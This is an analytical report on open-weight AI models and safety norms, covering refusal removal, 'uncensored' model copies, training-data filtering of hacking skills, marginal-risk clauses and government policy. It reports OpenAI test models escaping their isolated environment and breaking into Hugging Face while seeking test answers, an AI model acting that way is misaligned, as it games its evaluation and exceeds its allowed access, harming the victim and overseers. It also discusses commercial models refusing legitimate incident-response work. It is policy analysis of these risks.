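The American search company Perplexity tried to remove R1's limits for everyone by publishing a version that it described as "decensored". According to *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), the full version of one of the company's decensored models answered questions about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, but a compressed version refused. Compression stores each weight with less precision to save memory. The compressed version refused ten groups of topics that the full version did not. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid API ran the compressed version, so customers got refusals that the company had tested for and not found. The old behaviour had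 evidently remained in the model after Perplexity's retraining, and compression, a routine step taken to save money, brought it back.

A model that refuses nothing can still have a political slant. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, compared two models with "uncensored" copies that other people had made by removing the models' refusals. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and so has a stake in the study's main subject, Taiwan's status. The uncensored copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next answered every question about 1989, which the original had sometimes refused. But in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English, it still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China.

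The other model was Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, which shows that the slant does not have to come from a Chinese developer. Ko tested the original model on the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. It agreed with a probability of 0.91 when the statement was in Simplified characters, used in mainland China, and 0.06 when it was in Traditional characters, used in Taiwan. Ko then examined 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that text in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms for Taiwan 3.7 times as often as text in Traditional characters. The model very likely learned the slant from ordinary web text, although Nvidia also trained it on some material generated by Chinese models.

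A system prompt moved Qwen's score more than removing its refusals did. On Ko's scale, -1 stands for Beijing's position and +1 for the Taipei government's. Removing the refusals moved the score towards Taipei's position by 0.21 to 0.34. A four-sentence system prompt then brought the uncensored copy to between 0.93 and 0.97. An application developer who knows about the slant can largely replace it, at least on this question, without changing the weights, but few developers outside Taiwan are likely to look for it.

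Ko tested heavily compressed copies of only two models, so the exact scores may not hold for others. Still, the results fit those for fine-tuning. Refusals are fairly shallow and a little training can disturb them, whereas a model's view of the world comes from all of its training text. This suggests that the developer's longest-lasting influence on derivatives is also the one users are least likely to notice.

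### Deliberate removal

People also remove refusals on purpose. The House Homeland Security Committee put the cost of doing this to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at "a few thousand dollars in compute", a tiny fraction of what it costs to train such a model. GLM-5.3 is very large, and smaller models need much less computing power.

Most people who want such a model do not have to pay even that, because somebody else has already done the work and published the result. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. Only the more capable groups can modify a large model, but all of them can use a modified copy once it is on a public website. Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.3, acknowledges the problem, since it produced the framework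 jointly with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 of these models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. Hugging Face had marked only about a sixth of the 11,598 as unsuitable for general audiences. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a narrower search, covering January 2024 to early March 2026, and found 3,471 original models and 8,164 repackaged copies. Both counts depend on makers advertising their changes, so they miss models modified privately.

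The models are very hard to withdraw because each original had an average of 2.4 repackaged versions, usually on other people's accounts. After a tool automated much of the work in late 2025, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

Chinese models' share of new uncensored uploads rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the spring of 2025, and has since stayed at 43 to 51%. Over the same period, Qwen alone came to supply most new derivatives of all kinds, so Chinese models are not especially popular for removing refusals. People who remove refusals seem to start from whatever capable model is available, and Meta's Llama remains one of the most common choices.

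Not everyone who uses uncensored models wants to do harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used them. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, meaning built for purposes such as hacking or fraud, and 37% of the total were general chatbots. At least one commercial service has commissioned its own uncensored model and sells access to it. Some people have good reasons to want fewer refusals. Hall reports that Hugging Face first turned to American commercial models to help analyse an attack in the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into its systems. The commercial models refused to examine some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

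### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can also keep a model from learning a dangerous skill in the first place. Removing refusals cannot restore an ability the model never had. Tse and colleagues call filtering the training data one of the most durable defences now available for open weights.

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyber-related material from its training text and from the simulated tasks on which it practised, while keeping general coding. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved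 33.3%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

Moonshot's cuts doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Exploiting a flaw takes much the same abilities as finding and fixing one, so a model that becomes a far better programmer also becomes a better hacker, even without training in hacking. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower, though it would have scored higher than V4.1-Flash without the cuts. By that narrow measure, Moonshot did what it said it would, and the release added little to the hacking ability that anyone could already download.

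It is less clear how long the reduction will last. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. This means Moonshot left hacking material out of the later training after it had presumably already trained the base model on a good deal of that material. Research on durable filtering mostly concerns models that were never trained on such material.

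The best-known result of that kind comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered the text used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times the resistance achieved by the best methods applied after pretraining.

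Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got a much less reassuring result. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to about a billion parameters, leaving out the most medical fifth of their training text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to learn from before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Their largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of one book. Adding a standard technique for making a trained model "unlearn" a subject raised this to 150,000.

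Their own method worked better. At regular intervals during pretraining, they also trained the model to do worse on some of the medical text they had removed. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as many as with filtering alone, and its general abilities suffered little. The advantage grew with model size, and the smallest model needed only three times as many tokens as with filtering alone. Even so, two million tokens is about twenty books, which would not stop a determined person with the right texts.

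The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. Glarou and Jaggi's models were tiny by current standards, and medicine overlaps heavily with the biology they kept. Matching a small unfiltered model at predicting medical text is also an easy test. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that for large models, good training material may be the scarce resource, and it is easier to find for medicine than for weapons. Hacking is probably closer to medicine in this respect, since much security writing is public.

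Another weakness of filtering, which Tse and colleagues point out, is that a model may still work with dangerous material it never learned if a user supplies it or the model finds it through a search tool. Filtering also withholds the skill from every user of the weights, including people who defend software.

### A hundred deployments

To see how these changes add up, suppose 100 organisations and individuals use the same open-weight model. Sixty use it unchanged, 30 fine-tune it for their own purposes without thinking about refusals, and 10 use a copy without refusals.

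These numbers are invented, but the first two are fairly close to what download figures suggest. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned models received 21% of downloads on Hugging Face and models with continued pretraining another 16%. The last number is probably too high, because only about 1.7% of models on the site were uncensored in the 2025 count.

The model keeps the developer's refusals in all 60 unchanged deployments. Among the 30 that firms train further, the number depends on what they train the model to do. At the rates Cao and colleagues found, about 28 would keep their refusals if all the firms taught the model narrow tasks, but only three would if they all used general instructions. The developer's refusals therefore remain in between 63 and 88 of the 100 deployments, and in most of those nobody downstream has considered whether the model refuses the right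 things.

Most people in these deployments never ask for anything dangerous. They encounter the developer's defaults in smaller matters, such as how freely a model discusses medicines, whether it checks before deleting a file, or how it describes a disputed territory. If they come to see these defaults as normal for AI, the developer has influenced a norm. The 10 who chose a model without refusals have less effect on what others think is normal, because they know their model is unusual.

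Misuse follows a different pattern. Suppose the unchanged model complies with 2% of harmful requests, the fine-tuned versions with 20% on average, and the copies without refusals with 95%. The table shows the number of harmful answers if every deployment receives 100 harmful requests, and the number if each copy without refusals receives 1,000 because people who want to do harm will seek them out.

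| Group | Deployments | Harmful answers, equal requests | Harmful answers, ten times the requests to copies without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Fine-tuned | 30 | 600 | 600 |
| Refusals removed | 10 | 950 | 9,500 |
| Share from refusals removed | | 57% | 93% |

A tenth of the deployments produces more than half of the harmful answers in the first case and nearly all of them in the second. If only two deployments had removed refusals and the other eight had left the model unchanged, those two would still produce 72% of the harmful answers in the second case. A developer can therefore set the default behavior for most users and still have almost no control over misuse.

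The example's conclusion about norms changes if users are spread unevenly. If each fine-tuned deployment had four times as many users as each of the others, as a large company's support assistant easily might, 63% of users would use a fine-tuned model and 32% an unchanged one. The firms' choice of training data would then matter more than the developer's choices, even though most of those firms never meant to set norms.

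The misuse half depends on the model refusing harmful requests in the first place. GLM-5.3 refused none of the simulated attacks that Irregular gave it, so an attacker would gain nothing by removing refusals for requests like those. The House committee describes a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial firms in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If all 100 deployments complied with every such request and received equal numbers of them, the 10 with refusals removed would account for only a tenth of the harm. The developer's default would then affect misuse as well as norms.

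Filtering the training data affects all 100 deployments, including the 10 that use uncensored copies. Any knowledge that Moonshot's filtering kept out of K3.1 Pro is also missing from those copies until someone trains it back in. But when a request requires that knowledge, a filtered model tries to help and does worse instead of refusing, so its users don't learn what its developer thinks an AI should refuse.

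## How free models change the conduct of rival developers and governments

A free model can affect safety norms beyond its own users because other developers and governments react to it. A company whose customers can get a less restricted model for free has a reason to relax its own restrictions. Governments have to decide whether to limit free models, ease the rules for their own firms, or do neither. In the second half of 2026, much of the argument over these choices stemmed from a break-in at Hugging Face.

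### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials and spent a weekend moving through several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attacker as a swarm of AI agents that carried out many thousands of steps on their own. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said the agents were its own. Models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the models were essentially looking for the answers to OpenAI's tests.

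Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading commercial models through paid APIs. Their requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and did in hours what they say usually takes days. None of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company.

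Strict refusals clearly hinder defenders, who may run into them when they have little time to find another tool. Researchers run into them too. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to people who study defensive security, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

Exemptions can reduce this drawback. OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations use their most capable hacking models if they register, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, but a company under attack would need to have registered beforehand. Hugging Face similarly advised defenders to have a capable model checked and ready to run in-house before an incident. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

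A single incident cannot show how often safeguards block defenders. Hugging Face did not name the providers, and nobody has given the same logs to several models to compare them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that it is also unknown how long a provider would have taken to grant an exception, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed. Hugging Face is an unusual victim, since its staff work with large models every day. A hospital probably could not have set up GLM-5.2 during an attack.

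The case is also poor evidence about whether open release makes attacks more or less likely. The attacking models were closed, and OpenAI was testing them with reduced safeguards, so stricter refusals on public APIs would not have stopped them.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote on X that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he also mentioned 15 critical security bugs that Kimi K3 had fixed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. His argument is a simple form of marginal-risk reasoning.

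### The marginal-risk argument

An attacker who is refused by one model can turn to another. If a free model is nearly as good, the refusal mostly changes which model the attacker uses, so it prevents less harm than before. It still blocks as many honest users and loses the developer as many customers. By this argument, the developer should relax the safeguard once these drawbacks outweigh the harm prevented.

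Suppose 100 people want to use a closed model for attacks that would each do one unit of harm, and its safeguards stop 90 of them. With no alternative, the safeguards prevent 90 units of harm. Then a rival publishes a free model that is four fifths as useful to an attacker, and 60 of the 90 switch to it. They cause 48 units of harm, so the closed model's safeguards now prevent only 42. If the safeguards also block defensive work worth 50 units, they are no longer worth having after the free release.

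If only 40 people switched, the safeguards would still prevent 58 units and be worth keeping. The argument therefore depends on how many attackers would switch and how good the substitute is. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious actors elsewhere. He is probably right about skilled attackers with money. Casual attackers may give up after a refusal, and those who switch lose some capability because open models still trail closed ones at hacking.

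The argument that a release adds little risk becomes more dangerous when every developer uses it. A closed developer can point to free models that lack its safeguards, and the publisher of a free model can point to closed models that are already more capable. Both can be telling the truth, but small additions accumulate, as Tse and colleagues warn in the framework that Zhipu and Concordia AI wrote together. Ten successive releases that each raise the risk by 5% raise it by 63% in total.

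Marginal-risk reasoning also applies only to misuse, where an attacker can substitute one model for another. Each model adds its own risk of accidents. The existence of GLM-5.2 did not make OpenAI's test models any less likely to break into Hugging Face, so a developer cannot use a rival's weaker safeguards to excuse a model that escapes its tests.

### Clauses that allow safeguards to change

The leading American developers have written versions of this reasoning into their safety rules. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if the company can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It may do so only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly,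 and keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

The requirement to stay more protective is weak when the rival is an open-weight developer. People can strip the safeguards out of GLM-5.3, so almost any filter on OpenAI's servers would count as more protective. Less conspicuously, OpenAI's internal advisory group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. This is part of the ordinary decision, and the three conditions do not apply to it.

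Google DeepMind similarly wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that some mitigations do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers did the same.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The February 2026 version dropped that unconditional promise. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now separates the measures it expects to take whatever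 its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

Anthropic has kept part of its old promise for when it is ahead. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a free Chinese model good enough to remove that lead could end the obligation to wait.

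If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to go ahead, it has to publish how its models and protections compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the company's risk report. Without that argument, approval from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy is enough. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to what rivals already offer.

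A careless closed developer could trigger the companies' clauses too, but open-weight models fit them unusually well. A rival can download GLM-5.3 to confirm that it lacks comparable safeguards, whereas the protections around a closed model are partly hidden.

### What the closed developers did

OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to use its clause when Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, on 14 August 2026. Instead, OpenAI announced tighter rules on 18 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks, had kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and was adding monitoring and security earlier in development.

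OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for pacing development: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about the company's next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had met. This designation requires stronger safeguards and means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by publicly warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills come close to those of the best models.

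Anthropic re-released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June with stronger cybersecurity safeguards, according to the technology news site The Stack. The re-release followed pressure from Washington, which had blocked the models until then.

Competition has therefore weakened the written promises of closed developers more than their visible behaviour. OpenAI cut prices during the summer, probably in part because of Chinese models, but it did not offer weaker safeguards. One likely reason is that OpenAI is preparing to sell shares, and a serious incident would hurt it more than losing security customers would. Smaller changes would be harder to see. If a developer loosened a filter slightly because customers were leaving for Kimi, outsiders would have trouble telling that from an improvement in accuracy. OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, so the clause on rivals may change.

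### Who withholding delays

Commey uses a mathematical model to work out when a developer should withhold a dangerous AI model, given that some people can get a substitute elsewhere. Commey divides users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for another model, steal one or distil one. Opportunistic attackers mostly use what is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organisations, and some can find substitutes too.

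A developer can keep the model behind an API, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that skilled attackers can remove the safeguards from published weights, but that the safeguards still deter some casual misuse.

If the developer withholds the model, adversaries and defenders each obtain an adequate substitute after a random waiting time. Each group has a rate, written λ, and waits 1/λ years on average. Commey's illustrative starting values are 0.95 for adversaries, an average wait of just over a year, and 0.70 for defenders, about a year and five months. The probability that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth *q* to that group, publishing it therefore adds an expected

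q × e^(−λt)

to what the group can do at that date. With Commey's values for *q* (1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders), publication adds 0.43 for adversaries after one year and 0.47 for defenders. Adversaries gain less, although the model is more useful to them, because more of them would have found a substitute anyway.

When adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, withholding a model delays the defenders more. The Hugging Face case resembles this, although the investigators there found a substitute quickly. The result reverses if defenders are faster. For example, if adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5, publication adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders after a year. Opportunistic attackers have hardly any substitutes, so they gain nearly the full value of a release.

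The developer's best option depends on casual misuse, benefits to ordinary users and the harm that follows because nobody can recall the weights, as well as on how fast an adversary is. With Commey's starting values, giving defenders a head start ranks first, slightly ahead of publishing immediately with safeguards. Withholding is clearly worse, and publishing with minimal restrictions is worst. Commey then varied thirteen of the values together across 2,048 combinations.

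| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Head start for defenders, then release | 31.3% |
| Withholding behind an API | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, withholding rose to 32.3%, close to immediate release at 33.4%. Comparisons within the table's 2,048 combinations are more informative. Withholding is best in 25.3% of combinations with the slowest quarter of adversaries and 12.9% of those with the fastest. It is best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of casual misuse and 38.2% of those in the highest. Sacks and Stoica argue mainly from the effect of adversary speed, or how easily attackers find substitutes, but casual misuse matters more in this model.

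The model also gives a way to think about delays like Zhipu's. A head start helps only if defenders finish protecting their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights are published. If defenders complete this work at a rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. Commey's starting value for μ is 2.5, which means that defenders need about five months on average.

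| Length of head start | Probability that defenders are ready in time |
|---|---|
| Two weeks, as with GLM-5.3 | 9% |
| Six months | 60% |
| One year | 70% |

On these assumptions, two weeks helps very few defenders. Open models trail closed ones at hacking by about six months, which is much more useful, provided that defenders can use the closed models during that time. If the safeguards on those models block defenders, as they blocked Hugging Face, part of the head start is wasted.

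In the simpler, linear version of Commey's model, if one unit of defensive ability prevents one unit of harm, safeguards on published weights are worth having as long as defenders lose less than about a quarter of the AI model's protective value. Commey's starting assumption is that they lose 13%. Nobody has measured the real loss, for open or closed models, so we can't determine from the Hugging Face case whether current safeguards are below that threshold.

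The model assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, which is the biggest problem in applying it to Chinese open weights. A free release by a rival reaches both groups on the same day, so any advantage depends on who can use the weights first. In Commey's extension for this case, immediate release is better than giving defenders a head start only when defenders are quicker. Well-funded attackers with their own hardware may often be quicker than a small volunteer software project.

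### Caution among open-weight developers

Some open-weight developers have become more careful as their models improved. The joint framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, is the most detailed statement of what such care would involve. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish a green-zone model in full. It should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, for instance by giving vetted researchers access or offering only an API while it evaluates the weights. It should suspend the release of a red-zone model.

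The central idea is that a developer should treat an ability as dangerous sooner if it plans to publish the weights, because it has to assume that somebody with similar resources will retrain the model for the worst purpose. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test an adversarially fine-tuned version of a model as well as the version they intend to release. Commey notes that OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before publishing it in 2025.

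The framework also bases the strictness of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed them need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, those at the same level need standardised tests, and those well below need only light measures. This is sensible if the aim is to concentrate effort where a release adds most, but it also means that each advance by OpenAI or Anthropic reduces the testing required for a given open model. The marginal-risk clauses in the American frameworks can let closed developers loosen their safeguards because of open models, so the two kinds of rule could in principle loosen each other.

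The document is advice, and Zhipu has not bound itself to follow it. It gives no numerical thresholds, and it leaves out the risk of humans losing control of AI on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release makes this risk worse. It appeared after Zhipu had published GLM-5.3, the document's example of staged release. Zhipu first gave selected security partners access to the model, then opened it more widely through its API, and published the weights last.

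Zhipu's two-week wait was short by historical standards. OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a far weaker model, for 264 days in 2019. DeepLearning.AI's article describes Zhipu's approach as temporary guardrails, compared with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require.

| Developer | What it wrote or promised | What it did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Test and strengthen GLM-5.3's controls before publishing it | Waited two weeks and gave partners early access, but the published model refused none of Irregular's simulated attacks |
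| Moonshot | Avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with open weights | Removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training, which made the model somewhat worse at hacking |
| OpenAI | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks them, on three conditions | Paused some training and required stronger safeguards for Astra |
| Anthropic | Will not commit to industry-wide recommendations alone | Strengthened cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

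The Chinese developers' promises sound stricter than their actions have been, while the American developers have not used all the freedom they gave themselves. Of the two Chinese companies' steps, Moonshot's is more substantial because it changed what the model can do, at some loss of performance. Both companies still published models that are very good at hacking.

So far, open developers have adopted closed developers' safety practices, such as early access for defenders and tests for dangerous abilities, more than closed developers have adopted laxer habits from open ones. The reason is less clear. Zhipu and Moonshot may have been responding to the danger itself, to foreign criticism or to Chinese officials, who were then considering limits on overseas access. If they were responding mainly to officials, other Chinese developers would probably follow quickly, but developers outside China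 would have less reason to.

### Bans and tests in Washington

In June 2026 the US government pushed for stricter safeguards. It used export controls to stop Anthropic distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that a jailbreak could get past Fable's restrictions on hacking (Fortune, 2026). It also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its safeguards. A month later Sacks cited Hugging Face as proof that American safeguards were too strict. The unnamed providers may have been blocking requests partly because of the government's earlier demands, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

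The intrusion also revived a debate about banning open-weight models, and TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI* presents it in that context. The case gave opponents of a ban a strong example, since an American company had just defended itself with a Chinese model. The government decided against a ban that summer, as the open letter led by Nvidia had urged.

Dario Amodei responded to the letter by repeating his call for mandatory safety tests. A related proposal would require models from any country to pass safety tests before entering the American market. Such a rule would avoid the main weakness of a ban on Chinese models, which would do nothing about an equally dangerous American one. It would also be easier to defend abroad as a safety measure.

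Deciding what to test is difficult. Testing the weights with refusals removed would show what an attacker could do with a published model, but the best closed models would fail the same test by a wide margin. Testing each product with its filters on would favor closed models, because their filters are part of the product. A fair rule would test each model in the form available to attackers. Open-weight developers would find that test harder to pass, which would benefit Anthropic commercially but would also reflect a real difference in risk.

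Enforcement would work mainly through hosts and corporate users. The government could require Amazon or Airbnb to use only models that had passed review, much as it could punish them for hosting a sanctioned company's model. It could do little about private copies. If a foreign developer declined to submit its model, someone else would have to. Making the first large American host responsible might solve that problem, but it would also discourage hosts from offering new models.

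Congress has paid more attention to where models come from than to how they behave. In November the two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. Neither measure would require any model to meet a standard of safe behaviour. Trade measures and sanctions have the same limitation, because they target the developer's business rather than its model's behaviour. CAISI's tests do measure behaviour, but developers face no automatic penalty for poor results.

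State laws come closer to regulating conduct. GovAI observes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act build on company frameworks like Anthropic's. These laws require large developers to publish a safety framework but let them decide much of its content, so a company could presumably include a clause about rivals without breaking the law. California's most extensive requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Moonshot, one of the most important open-weight developers, was earning less than that in June 2026, so it may have fallen below the threshold, at least until K3 became a success.

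Competition from free models has mostly made Washington reluctant to add restrictions on open release. It has not yet led the government to drop a safety requirement, largely because few federal ones existed. The clearest federal intervention of the year, the June restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, made American models stricter for a while. Sacks's argument shows how free models could weaken the case for the next such intervention, since companies can now say that intervening would only send customers to China.

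### Beijing and the talks with Washington

Chinese policy has moved towards control, at least on paper. The export list proposed in October would require licences for the largest models, though open releases would be approved automatically. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wants model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses, according to Tse and colleagues. These are recommendations and would not stop a developer from publishing a model like GLM-5.3.

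Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in the United States in late September 2026, Hall reported that they were expected to discuss AI safety. The main measures of the following weeks were the Chinese export draft and the House committees' recommendations. The two countries produced these separately, and both measures dealt more with the other country's access or influence than with the safety of models.

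An agreement between Washington and Beijing could in theory solve a problem that neither can solve alone. Washington loses little by restricting dangerous open releases if Beijing does the same, but it gives up customers and influence if Beijing does not. Anthropic makes the same point about companies in its scaling policy, and recommends that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Open weights make one part of an agreement easier to verify, because each side can download and test the other's published models. It would be harder to check whether the other side had given an unpublished model to its army.

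### Open models under the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further than either country in setting legal safety duties for open models, though its AI Act generally treats them more leniently than closed ones. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that closed developers must provide to regulators and to companies building on their models. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

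The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. Training a model of Kimi K3's size very probably takes more than that. Developers of systemic-risk open models have the same duties as developers of closed ones, including evaluating the model, testing it against attacks, reporting serious incidents and protecting its security. The EU's code of practice explains how to meet these duties.

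Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence that restricts users above a certain size does not count as free and open. Moonshot requires large hosts of K3 to negotiate a separate agreement, which would probably disqualify the model even if it were small enough to avoid the systemic-risk rules. DeepSeek's R1 has no such restriction.

A company that modifies a model counts as the provider of a new model, with a developer's duties, if its changes significantly alter the original's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission suggests a threshold of a third of the original training compute, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The 30 firms in the earlier example that weaken a model's refusals by accident would therefore rarely take on those duties, although they are often the only ones able to notice the damage.

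Some of the duties are also hard to apply to open weights. For example, a developer that has published its weights will learn of a serious incident only if somebody reports it. The Act's original timetable gave the Commission the power to fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026. It could use that power against Moonshot or Zhipu if they sell in Europe, but a Chinese developer that publishes weights and has no European business would have little to lose by ignoring a fine.
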